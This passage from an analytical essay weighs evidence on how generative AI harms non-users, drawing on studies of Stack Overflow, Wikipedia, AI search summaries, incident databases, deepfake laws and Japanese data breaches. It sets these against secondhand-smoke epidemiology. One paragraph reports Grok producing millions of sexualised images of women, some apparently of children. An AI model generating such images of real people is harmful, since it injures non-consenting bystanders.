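OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At that time programmers often took their questions to Stack Overflow, a public website where volunteers answer them and anyone can read the answers. ChatGPT became available in most countries at once, so researchers could not compare one city with another and had to look for websites it was less likely to affect for comparison.

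del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, chose four. Two were mathematics forums, because early versions of ChatGPT were bad at mathematics. The others served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. Over the six months after the launch, Stack Overflow's weekly posts fell by an average of 15 per cent relative to these sites, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 24 per cent. By the end of April 2023 the gap had reached about 25 per cent. Questions alone fell by 10 per cent, which could be chance. Some users of the other four sites had probably switched to ChatGPT too, so these figures may be underestimates.

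Weekly posts on Stack Overflow were falling long before ChatGPT's launch. They fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and then to 40,000 within six months of the launch. The paper describes that last drop as more than five years' worth of the earlier decline, but at the 7,000 posts a year it reports, a drop of 20,000 is about three years' worth. The comparison sites help separate ChatGPT's effect from the earlier decline. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024), which has no comparison group, reports that the number of questions with an accepted answer fell by 26 per cent after ChatGPT's release, from 212,775 to 157,187. An unknown part of that fall is due to the earlier decline.

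*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) estimated how much traffic Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT. The estimate came from a weighted mix of sites, drawn from 1,000 popular websites, whose combined traffic had closely tracked Stack Overflow's before the launch. By mid-March 2023, Stack Overflow had about a million (12 per cent) fewer visitors a day than predicted. Posting in Reddit's programming communities, which cover the same topics, did not decline. Burtch and his co-authors think this is because people go to Reddit partly for company.

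In both studies, only one site received the "treatment", so anything else that happened to Stack Overflow that winter would look like an effect of ChatGPT. But two quite different comparisons show a sudden drop, and it was larger for the programming languages most common in ChatGPT's training data. A general slump in the software industry would not obviously produce that pattern.

By May 2024 weekly posts were down to 30,000. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their comparison that far, because by then chatbots had improved at mathematics and Russian and Chinese programmers had models of their own. This is a general problem for studies of AI, because a useful chatbot eventually reaches the whole comparison group, unlike a smoking ban in one city, which leaves the next city unchanged.

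### How private answers drain a public site

Suppose a software update produces a new error message, and the first programmer to see it asks a chatbot instead of posting on Stack Overflow. The next hundred people who search for that error then find no public answer. Those who use chatbots lose little, but those who distrust chatbots or whose employers forbid them lose an answer they could have used.

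The loss can lead to further losses, because volunteers answer questions partly to win recognition, and a smaller audience offers less of it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that this is why experienced Stack Overflow users cut back more on answers than on questions. The private conversations also belong to the company that runs the chatbot, which can learn from them while its competitors cannot.

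Something similar may be happening on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. *Coding Alone?* reports that the link between people's output and their participation in public reviews and discussion has weakened with AI assistance. The paper did not measure whether programmers as a group have become worse at solving problems.

These studies did not measure whether people who search without a chatbot can still find correct answers, which is the outcome that matters to non-users. A count of weekly posts measures how fast the public stock of answers is growing, but the old answers are still online and most searches may be for old problems. Researchers could test the outcome directly by collecting error messages from recently released software each year, asking programmers to solve them using ordinary web search with no AI, and recording how many succeed and how long it takes. If the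 results got worse for new software but not for old, the loss of new public answers would be hurting people who never chose to use a chatbot.

### Were the lost questions worth having?

If ChatGPT mainly replaced questions that nobody else would have wanted to read, the public has lost little. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked for this and did not find it. The share of posts that other users voted down stayed flat, and posting by users with some experience fell about as much as posting by beginners with only a few posts. Burtch and colleagues found instead that newer users were the most likely to leave and that the remaining questions used longer words, which they took as a sign of complexity.

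*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, supports Burtch on question difficulty. It used an AI model to sort 54,600 Python questions, posted between 2020 and 2025, by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33 per cent before ChatGPT to 7 per cent three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent. The fall in easy questions was concentrated in popular topics, where a chatbot had plenty of examples to learn from. The study found no similar shift between popular and rare topics in an earlier window, from 2019 to 2022.

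The two findings are compatible, because votes measure whether readers liked a question and chatbots in early 2023 were much worse than those of 2025. But Han's figures are shares, so if the total number of questions fell by more than about 72 per cent, the number of advanced questions also fell, even though their share rose. Weekly posts of all kinds had already halved by May 2024.

Easy questions can also be valuable. A beginner's question about a common task may help thousands of later readers, far more than an advanced question about an unusual database. For long-established software, somebody has almost certainly asked the easy questions already, so losing them hurts the public most when the software is new.

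The people who switched presumably did so because chatbots served them better. A chatbot answers in seconds, and today's models handle routine programming problems far better than the first ChatGPT did. This benefit may well exceed the loss, but it goes mostly to users, and some of the loss falls on people who do not share the benefit. Beginners may also gain less than they think, because non-experts have the most trouble spotting a chatbot's mistakes, according to research cited by Burtch and colleagues.

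### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia fits the theory less well, since its articles have not obviously gotten worse. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compares the months before and after ChatGPT's release in many languages. The number of editors changed significantly in only five, and ChatGPT was not available in three of those (Russian, Uzbek and Vietnamese). This suggests that ordinary fluctuation explains most of the changes.

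*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) looked for losses on particular articles that totals might hide. The researchers asked the model behind ChatGPT to write encyclopedia entries on the subjects of 2,206 popular and recently created articles, then compared the results with the real articles. After ChatGPT's launch, articles that the model could imitate well lost views relative to those it imitated badly. The difference in edits was small and could be due to chance.

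Even the result on views is weaker than it looks. Views of the easily imitated articles hardly changed, and the gap opened because views of the other articles rose. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so the articles it imitated badly were probably more often about recent events, and a busy year of news would have raised their readership even without ChatGPT. The study offers very little evidence that people have stopped maintaining Wikipedia.

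### Answers on the search page

A more recent change affects people who never open a chatbot. In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews, language-model summaries that usually appear above the list of links. They did not reach the European Union by default until early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the delay to compare about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German versions.

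Before May 2024 the English articles received an average of 4,222 visits a month from search engines. For the rest of the year they received 3,559, a fall of 16 per cent. Visits to the German articles also fell, from 624 to 557, or 11 per cent. If visits to the English articles had fallen by the same percentage, they would have been about 3,764 a month. The actual figure is 5.5 per cent lower. The same comparison with the French articles gives a gap of 4.8 per cent. The researchers estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month.

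A test using a false launch date of March 2024 found no significant effect, which is reassuring. But the estimate is fairly sensitive to the assumption of parallel trends. It stays clearly below zero only if the English and German series drifted apart after May by less than about 40 per cent of the largest shift between them before May. The estimate also depends heavily on the comparison language, since using Japanese gives 16.5 per cent. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a loss of about 15 per cent for English Wikipedia, apparently from an earlier version of this research.

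*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomized experiment, which avoids the problem. For two weeks, 1,065 Americans used a browser extension that, for a randomly chosen group, removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. When Google produced a summary, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary links per search, against 0.61 for those whose extension had hidden it, a fall of 38 per cent. In searches that produced no summary, the groups behaved alike. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a later account of the experiment, gives the fall as 39.8 per cent and reports that people who clicked through after seeing a summary stayed on the websites no longer than people who had not seen one.

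Summaries appeared on 42 per cent of searches. If those searches would otherwise have brought as many clicks as the rest, websites lost about 16 per cent of their clicks from Google overall. Participants used desktop computers and had signed up for paid online studies, so the figure for the whole public may differ. In an observational study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users also clicked less often when a summary appeared. They clicked a result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. Some of that gap arises because summaries appear mostly on factual questions, which often need no further reading.

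Users whose extension hid the summaries were as satisfied with their searches as those who saw them. This weakens the argument that websites lose visitors because the summaries serve readers better, though a survey after two weeks might not detect a few seconds saved on each search.

### What publishers lost

News publishers depend on visits for advertising and subscriptions. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* reports that their visits from search engines were stable until May 2024 and then declined. Google changed its ranking system in August 2024, so AI summaries may not explain all of the decline. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, a period that starts seven months before ChatGPT's release.

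The same article describes research by Padilla and colleagues on 2,041 Americans who took up chatbots in their first year. They searched the web as much as before for about five months, then their searches fell by 21.7 per cent. Their traffic to the 500 biggest websites did not change significantly, but traffic to the smallest sites, which together make up a quarter of the total, fell by 41.8 per cent. The study compared them with people who had not yet started using chatbots and who may have differed in other ways.

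Some publishers tried to protect themselves by blocking AI crawlers. In the following weeks, large publishers that did so had about 7 per cent fewer visits than those that did not. The estimate for human readers alone is similar but less certain. The publishers that blocked crawlers may have lost readers because chatbots stopped mentioning them, or because they were already doing worse than the others.

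A lost visit hurts the publisher, but in Pigou's terms much of that loss is ordinary competition. It harms readers in general only if publishers then produce less that is worth reading. In *Your AI butler will serve you "factslop"*, an essay for the Reuters Institute, Gorchinskaya predicts that news organisations will collapse until only propagandists and advertisers are left to supply AI systems. So far the evidence is mixed. Business Insider cut 21 per cent of its staff, but the share of job advertisements for editorial work rose across the publishers in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*.

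### Bans as tests

If ChatGPT drew people away from public websites, taking it away should bring some of them back. This could be tested in Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for about four weeks in April 2023 after the data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. Like Helena's smoking ban, Italy's ban started and ended suddenly, but it was much easier to get around. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite research that found a spike in the use of VPNs and Tor, tools that hide where a person is connecting from.

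A study of Italy's ban could check whether Italians posted more questions and answers in public during those four weeks and fewer afterwards. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not test this, and the ban may have been too short for a change to show. The estimated effect on Stack Overflow took about two months to appear after ChatGPT's launch, and a habit may take as long to reverse. Finding no change in Italy would therefore be weak evidence of what a lasting ban would do.

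Websites can also ban AI-written posts, as Stack Overflow did on 5 December 2022 (*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, 2026). Such a ban can keep generated text off the site if moderators can recognise it, but it cannot make people ask their questions there. Posting kept falling for years under the ban, which suggests that the site lost people mainly because they switched to chatbots, not because generated answers drove them away. The ban itself may have slightly lowered the number of posts, because moderators were deleting some. To measure the ban's effect, researchers would need to compare Stack Overflow with similar sites that allowed AI text or banned it at a different time.

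Google now lets website owners keep their pages out of its AI features. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) describes a trial by Zyppy, a firm that advises on search rankings. Zyppy opted out on 1 September 2026 and back in on 29 September. Its appearances in Google's AI features fell by more than 99 per cent within an hour and returned when it opted back in. The trial shows that opting out works, but not whether it brought the site more visitors, because users who saw a summary built from other sources may still not have clicked.

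In June 2026 Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to offer publishers such an opt-out, and gave it up to nine months to comply. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because the publishers that opt out will probably be those losing the most readers. A group of local newspapers could avoid this problem by drawing lots to decide which of them opt out for a year. Researchers could then count visits to each paper and, more importantly for people who don't use AI, the original local stories it published.

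## Incident records and victims' reports

Legislatures and courts usually first hear about a harm from somebody who has suffered it, and a count of lost website visits doesn't identify such a person. For secondhand smoke, those people included Donna Shimp, the telephone company employee in New Jersey, and thousands of flight attendants. For AI, they include women and girls whose faces other people have put into pornography. How much a victim can prove depends on the harm, and Shimp could prove much more than the flight attendants.

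### One woman's symptoms and another's cancer

Shimp told the court that cigarette smoke gave her nosebleeds, headaches, nausea and damaged corneas, and that a single smoker sitting near her could trigger these symptoms. Because she fell ill when a colleague lit a cigarette, she could show whose smoke was responsible without a study of thousands of people. Her complaint would have stood even if smoke had turned out not to cause cancer in nonsmokers.

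Norma Broin, an American Airlines flight attendant who had never smoked, learned in 1989, at age 32, that she had lung cancer. Two years later she became the lead plaintiff in a Miami class action against the cigarette companies on behalf of nonsmoking flight attendants who had worked in smoky cabins. Her illness was far worse than Shimp's but much harder to blame on anyone, because no test could show whether smoke had caused her tumour.

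Epidemiology could only give her odds. Suppose secondhand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by 25 per cent, roughly what the studies of smokers' wives found. Of every 125 exposed women who get the disease, 100 would have got it anyway, so the chance that smoke caused any one woman's cancer is 25 in 125, or 20 per cent. The general formula is:

chance that the exposure caused one person's case = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

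The probability that exposure caused a particular person's illness passes 50 per cent only when the relative risk is above 2. American civil courts ask whether a cause is more likely than not, so a relative risk of 1.25 can justify banning smoking on aircraft but be too low for a sick flight attendant to win damages. Cabin crews may have breathed more smoke than smokers' wives, but they would have needed evidence that it more than doubled their risk.

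The companies settled in 1997, paying $300 million for a research foundation and nothing to the flight attendants, who kept the right to sue individually. In those suits the companies would bear the burden of proof on whether secondhand smoke can cause lung cancer and several other diseases, but each woman still had to prove that it had caused her own illness. In 2002 a jury awarded Lynn French $5.5 million for chronic sinus disease, and the judge cut the award to $500,000. Most of the others who went to trial lost.

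### What 499 incidents show

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied whom generative AI has harmed. They searched two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and kept the 499 incidents in which a system that produces text, images, audio or video was at fault. Two researchers coded a random tenth together, then coded the rest separately and resolved every disagreement through discussion. For each incident they recorded up to two victims, up to two harms, and every human or technical failure that contributed.

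The classification separated people who "directly and intentionally" interact with a system from everyone else, which is nearly the same as separating users from non-users. Most incidents harmed people in the second group. The largest category, with 178 entries, covers impersonation and the loss of rights over one's own work or likeness, and the victim was a non-user in all but one case. Users were most often harmed by hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were fact.

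In 301 incidents, or 60 per cent, something went wrong in how a person used the system. Malicious use accounted for 198 of these, mostly deepfakes made for fraud, pornography or political deception. Flaws in development contributed to 118 incidents and flaws in design to 112, and some incidents had more than one kind of failure. On accountability, Li and her co-authors conclude that people who enjoy a technology normally run its risks too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but that someone who makes a deepfake of a classmate risks little from the software.

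These counts can be set against the five candidate harms to non-users:

| Candidate harm | Closest entries in the records | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media depicting real people | Impersonation or identity theft | 108 |
| | Sexualization | 46 |
| Machine-written text | Swamped editors, recruiters and similar | 26 |
| | Pollution of the information ecosystem | 10 |
| Data-centre costs to neighbours | Excessive energy use | 1 |
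| | Pollution | 1 |
| Degraded training corpora | None | 0 |
| Drained knowledge sites | None | 0 |

The zeros are not evidence that these harms are absent, because both databases define an incident as a single event. Li and colleagues say that harms which build up over months or years are therefore unlikely to appear. For example, no one would file a report because a forum had slightly fewer answers than it would otherwise have had. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) used harms to workers to investigate the limits of incident trackers as evidence for policy. Job loss appears once in the 499 incidents.

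Press interest also distorts the count, as Li's team acknowledges. Suppose chatbots give 10,000 users harmful advice and newspapers report one case in 1,000, while deepfakes harm 500 bystanders and newspapers report one case in ten. The database would then hold 10 harmed users and 50 harmed bystanders, although 20 times as many users were harmed. An incident database cannot yield a rate, because it does not cover a defined population like the 91,540 wives in Hirayama's study.

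The third limit is what the team calls worst-case coding, which meant assuming the worst when a report did not make clear whether anyone had been hurt. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, the coders treated the decision as a mistake. If an incident involved more than two harms, they kept the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by how many people a harm could reach. That rule favours "society" over a single user, so it probably raised the share of harm recorded as falling on outsiders. The 95 incidents of political manipulation deserve particular caution, because a fake video of a candidate can count as a harm to society even if hardly anyone believed it.

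An earlier study, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024), reached the opposite result. Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify 639 incidents involving AI of every kind, and found that the great majority harmed the person dealing directly with the system and that most of the harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology, because older AI mostly makes decisions or predictions about the person dealing with it, whereas a generated image can reach people who have never seen the program. *Not My Voice!*, a 2024 study of programs that imitate speech, supports their explanation, as it also found that most harms fell on someone other than the user.

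This explanation is probably right about deepfakes, but definitions may account for part of the gap. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm has dealt with an AI system without choosing to. If Velázquez's classifier counted her as interacting with the system, she would be a user in that study and a bystander in Li's. If both teams coded the same 200 incidents, the results would show how much of the gap comes from their definitions.

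Companies could fill some of the gaps in press reports, but they seldom do. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risk warnings that companies must give American investors. For the 1,901 incidents that could be matched, the filings mentioned the relevant kind of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. The 67 per cent figure is generous, because almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI. The 2 per cent figure for the filings is unsurprising, because companies are legally required to disclose what would matter to an investor. Changes to Google's search cost independent Turkish news sites 60 to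 80 per cent of their traffic, for example, but that loss may not matter to Alphabet's shareholders.

Outsiders may miss the same harms. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 960 Americans, found that people widely recognised failures visible in a system's output but often did not know about problems in how developers collect data. People are unlikely to report problems they don't know about, so victims' reports may undercount these harms.

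Booth (2026) reports in TIME that reports to the AI Incident Database grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October. An MIT tracker that classifies the same database attributes about half of reported incidents to generators of images, voices and video. But *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that raw counts can rise because AI is doing more damage, more people are using it, or journalists have become more interested. The growth in reports therefore cannot show that any one person's risk has gone up.

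### Sexual deepfakes

For one harm, deepfake pornography, a single case proves nearly everything a bystander argument needs. A woman whose colleague has put her face on a pornographic film is identifiable, never agreed to it and gains nothing from the software. Unlike Broin, she does not have to show that exposure probably caused her injury, because the film itself is the injury and somebody had to make it. It does not help her much if viewers know the film is fake, since deepfakes of politicians lowered opinions of them even among viewers who realised they were fake.

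Attribution can still fail in practice. The culprit may be anonymous. Li and colleagues found that wherever reports identified the "nudification" tool, which turns an ordinary photograph into a nude, its makers had built it on a freely available model such as Stable Diffusion, whose developer cannot easily control what others do with a copy. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of responses to AI harms, found that having an identifiable responsible party does not necessarily bring more accountability.

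A single victim's report cannot show how common the abuse is. Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2 per cent said that someone had made or shared fake sexual images of them. In 2024 the child protection group Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and about 6 per cent said they had been victims. About 13 per cent knew a victim, but that figure overstates how common the abuse is because many classmates may know the same victim.

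The survey figures are uncertain because surveys, like AI-text detectors, produce false positives. If 1 per cent of people who were never victims tick "yes" by mistake or as a joke, the Rogan–Gladen correction reduces 2.2 per cent to about 1.2. Surveys also miss victims who have never found out that fake images of them exist. The exact figure matters for deciding how much to spend on enforcement, but the case for a law does not depend on it, because even 1 per cent of adults would be a very large number of victims.

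In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs the women had posted. Grok posted the results publicly in its replies. From a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised and did not establish how many images showed real people who had not consented, so the estimate is not a count of victims. In January X restricted image generation to paying subscribers, and then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes.

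Unlike most suppliers of deepfake tools, Grok's owner also ran X, the network that displayed the output, so women could complain to an identifiable company. X's position was similar to that of Shimp's employer, which controlled the workplace where other people smoked.

### Rules for those who publish and those who supply

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or realistic fakes. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Li and colleagues object that such measures leave victims to find each copy and request its removal. Civil liberties groups worry that platforms will delete lawful pictures because deleting is faster than checking.

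The European Union's ban on AI nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Nobody may sell, supply or use an AI system that produces realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent", according to the text quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies mostly to businesses, because the EU's definition of "deployer" excludes private individuals using AI at home. A teenager who fakes pictures of a classmate is a matter for national criminal law.

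Makers of general-purpose image generators must also take precautions. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, companies may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against making this material, such as abuse detection. On the day the ban took effect, a grace period also ended for older generators, whose output must now carry a machine-readable mark showing that AI made it. The mark may help investigators, but it does little for the person pictured.

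NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That was only one day into the ban, too early to judge its effect. Regulators should repeat the check after six months and count visits as well as sites, because closing the largest site achieves little if its customers move to another.

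### The speech obstacle

American courts did not treat lighting a cigarette in a restaurant as speech, though a tobacco industry lawyer once argued that a Virginia town's nonsmoking sections violated free speech. Legislators needed only a reasonable basis for restricting smoking, and they had one long before the lung cancer studies. Tobacco companies did win cases about their advertising. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's limits on outdoor cigarette advertisements near schools.

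A fake video of a politician is speech, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. That September, California passed two laws, one allowing people to sue over deceptive deepfakes spread around an election and the other requiring large platforms to remove or label them. Kohls challenged the laws in court, and in October Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the first, writing that most of it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck down both, the first under the First Amendment and the second because it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

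Mendez applied strict scrutiny, the test for laws that single out speech by its content. It requires the state to have a compelling reason and to show that no less restrictive measure would work. He accepted that California had an interest in fair elections but thought that more speech, such as a candidate's public correction, was the better remedy. The experiment in which a fake Nancy Pelosi video damaged her even among viewers who knew it was fake gives reason to doubt this. But one experiment with a week's follow-up is weak support for a law that punishes political speech.

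In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's law against election deepfakes but did not endorse it. The judge refused partly because Kohls's videos were recognisable parody, which the law probably did not cover. The judge also excluded the state's expert evidence on the harm deepfakes do, because the expert had used a chatbot in drafting his statement and cited articles that do not exist.

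Laws on intimate images have fared much better in court. In 2020 Minnesota's Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and upheld a ban on distributing private sexual pictures without consent. That case concerned real photographs, so it does not settle whether states can ban fakes, which reveal no private facts. But the reasons California lost apply poorly to fake intimate images. Public rebuttal can help a senator shown in a false video, but it does little for a girl whose classmates have shared a fake nude of her. A state can also write a narrow rule based on consent, without judging whether political speech is deceptive.

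### Swamped editors and software maintainers

In the 26 incidents that Li and colleagues call "overburdening ecosystems", people must sort human work from machine output. It was the only harm they found that earlier classifications had missed. Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, closed it to submissions in February 2023 after receiving about 500 machine-written stories in under three weeks, against about 700 from human writers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a free program that a great many devices use to transfer data, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports of security flaws were worthless AI output, and that only about one report in twenty had described a real flaw. In January 2026 he ended curl's payments for finding flaws.

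The harm to these non-users is easy to understand and each victim can describe it, but it makes a weaker case than a deepfake does. Wasting an hour on reading is part of many jobs, and dishonest or hopeless submissions existed long before chatbots. Clarke and Stenberg could also protect themselves by refusing submissions, though this shifts part of the loss to new writers and honest researchers they would have welcomed.

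Maintainers have better evidence than the incident databases in one respect. A maintainer who logs every report can calculate the share that are bad and track it over time. Among the reports Stenberg received, the share that were genuine fell from more than 15 per cent in earlier years to under 5 per cent. But payments for reports may have attracted opportunists even without AI, and he had to judge for himself which reports a machine had written. AI also helped him in September 2025, when a researcher using AI tools sent him a long list of suspected faults that led to about 50 fixes. A fair account of the burden on maintainers would subtract that benefit.

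### Break-ins in Japan

The number of companies in Japan reporting that intruders had accessed personal data rose steeply in autumn 2026. The table gives monthly figures from *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary by Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, with a daily average added.

| Month of report, 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day |
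|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The 2,094 reports exceed the 1,256 for the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article. The regulator counts about 260 million people in the leaked records, more than twice Japan's population, because it counts a person again each time a different company loses their data. Almost all of these people are bystanders to whatever tools the attackers used.

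*Double Trouble* says many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools. The regulator's summary does not mention AI, but some evidence suggests that attackers were using it. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that an investigation had found around 1,000 suspect servers since October, most of them hosting AI tools that search for weaknesses and steal configuration files. However, a server can search for weaknesses without breaking into anything.

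The number of reports may also exaggerate the number of attacks. When a company hands its customer data to a contractor, both may report the same breach, according to a footnote in the regulator's summary. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on 13 November on KARTE, an information distribution service, that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the 2,094 the regulator received between 1 April and 16 October. A jump like October's could therefore come from a few attacks on shared services, whether or not the attackers used AI.

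A customer whose address leaked can prove that a company lost it, and may win compensation, but neither she nor the company can prove that the thief needed AI. Investigators could make progress by comparing a random sample of breached companies with a sample of similar companies that had not been breached, checking both groups' logs for traffic from the 1,000 suspect servers. If 60 per cent of the breached companies and 55 per cent of the others had received such traffic, the servers would have been probing companies widely, and their presence in a victim's logs would be weak evidence of how the thief got in.

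## Estimates of the total cost to others

Norma Broin could not prove that smoke in aircraft cabins caused her lung cancer, but epidemiologists could estimate how many such cancers secondhand smoke was causing, and economists could try to estimate their total cost.

### From a relative risk to a death toll

Take a million nonsmokers, of whom 600,000 breathe other people's smoke, and a disease that kills 10 in every 100,000 unexposed people a year. If the relative risk is 1.2, it kills 12 in every 100,000 exposed people. The unexposed group has 40 deaths and the exposed group has 72, which makes 112. Without the smoke there would have been 100, so smoke accounts for 12 deaths in 112, or about 11 per cent. This share is the attributable fraction:

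attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the share of people exposed and RR is the relative risk, so the example gives 0.12 divided by 1.12. The formula assumes that exposure causes all of the excess risk. If half of the excess were due to concealed smoking or diet, the fraction would fall to about 6 per cent.

In its 1992 report the EPA estimated that secondhand smoke caused about 3,000 lung-cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers. The total depends heavily on whom one counts as exposed. If 18,000 nonsmokers die of lung cancer in a year and the relative risk from exposure is 1.2, smoke causes about 1,900 of those deaths when 60 per cent of nonsmokers are exposed and 3,000 when all of them are. The EPA counted smoke at work and in public places as well as at home, so it classed far more people as exposed than it would have by counting smoke at home alone.

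The toll from heart disease is much larger because the disease is much more common. The federal government later estimated that secondhand smoke killed about 34,000 American nonsmokers a year through heart disease and about 7,300 through lung cancer. The heart disease estimate is also more disputed. Smokers have perhaps two to four times a nonsmoker's risk of heart disease, and an exposed nonsmoker takes in about 1 per cent of a smoker's dose. If risk rose in proportion to dose, exposure would raise a nonsmoker's risk by 1 to 3 per cent, but studies typically find an increase of about 25 per cent.

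Defenders of the larger figure reply that blood platelets and artery walls react strongly to a little smoke and only slightly more to a lot. Laboratory experiments on brief exposure support this, but a small error in the relative risk greatly changes the estimated number of deaths. If 300,000 nonsmokers die of heart disease in a year and 60 per cent are exposed, secondhand smoke causes about 32,000 of those deaths at a relative risk of 1.2 and about 8,700 at 1.05. The evidence that secondhand smoke causes heart disease is good, but the estimated total could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

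### How many smokers per death

Yousuf, Hofstra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimated Worldwide Mortality Attributed to Secondhand Tobacco Smoke Exposure, 1990-2016*, tried to make the worldwide toll easier to grasp by comparing deaths with the number of smokers. Secondhand smoke caused an estimated 883,930 deaths in 2016, a figure calculated from attributable fractions, not counted from death certificates. About 988 million people smoked that year, or 1,118 for each death. The average daily smoker smokes for 24 years, so one bystander's death corresponds to about 47 smokers over their smoking lives.

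The published figure for 2016 is 52.3 smokers per death, up from 31.3 in 1990, because Yousuf and his co-authors also adjusted for how much people smoked. They say they multiplied the number of smokers by the packs each smoked per day (1.2 in 1990 and 0.89 in 2016), but their published figures match only if one divides by the packs instead. Multiplying gives about 45 pack-a-day smokers per death in 1990 and 41 in 2016. One death for every 40 to 50 smokers is still a fair summary of the estimate, but the improvement since 1990, which they thought probably reflected smoking bans and other measures, disappears.

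The ages of those who died are a better sign of progress than the total number of deaths. Children under five made up 29 per cent of the estimated deaths in 1990 and 6 per cent in 2016, when more than half of those who died were 70 or older. Total deaths fell by only 7 per cent, but the years of life lost must have fallen by much more.

### Do smokers cost other people money?

In 1989 the economist Willard Manning and colleagues published an article in *JAMA* on whether smokers cover the costs they impose on others. Nonsmokers help to pay for smokers' medical care and life insurance, but smokers die earlier, so they collect less from the pensions and nursing-home programmes they have paid into. Manning's team put the net cost to others at about 15 cents a pack, less than the average cigarette tax of 37 cents. In the 1990s the economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that smokers saved other people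 money even before counting the taxes, because the savings from early death exceeded the costs.

These figures cover payments through insurance, pensions and public budgets, but exclude the value of bystanders' lives. At 25 billion packs a year, roughly the US level in the early 1990s, and $5 million per life, the EPA's estimate of 3,000 lung-cancer deaths adds 60 cents a pack, more than the 1989 cigarette tax. The estimate of 34,000 heart-disease deaths adds $6.80. Whether smokers cover the costs they impose on others therefore depends much more on the disputed heart-disease toll than on pensions.

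The total also depends on who counts as another person. Manning's team left the losses of a smoker's family out of the cost to others because it treated the family as part of the smoker's household. But the best evidence of harm was for the wives in Hirayama's study, and a child in a smoky kitchen has not agreed to the exposure. An account of harm to non-users should include family members.

### Power stations and backup generators

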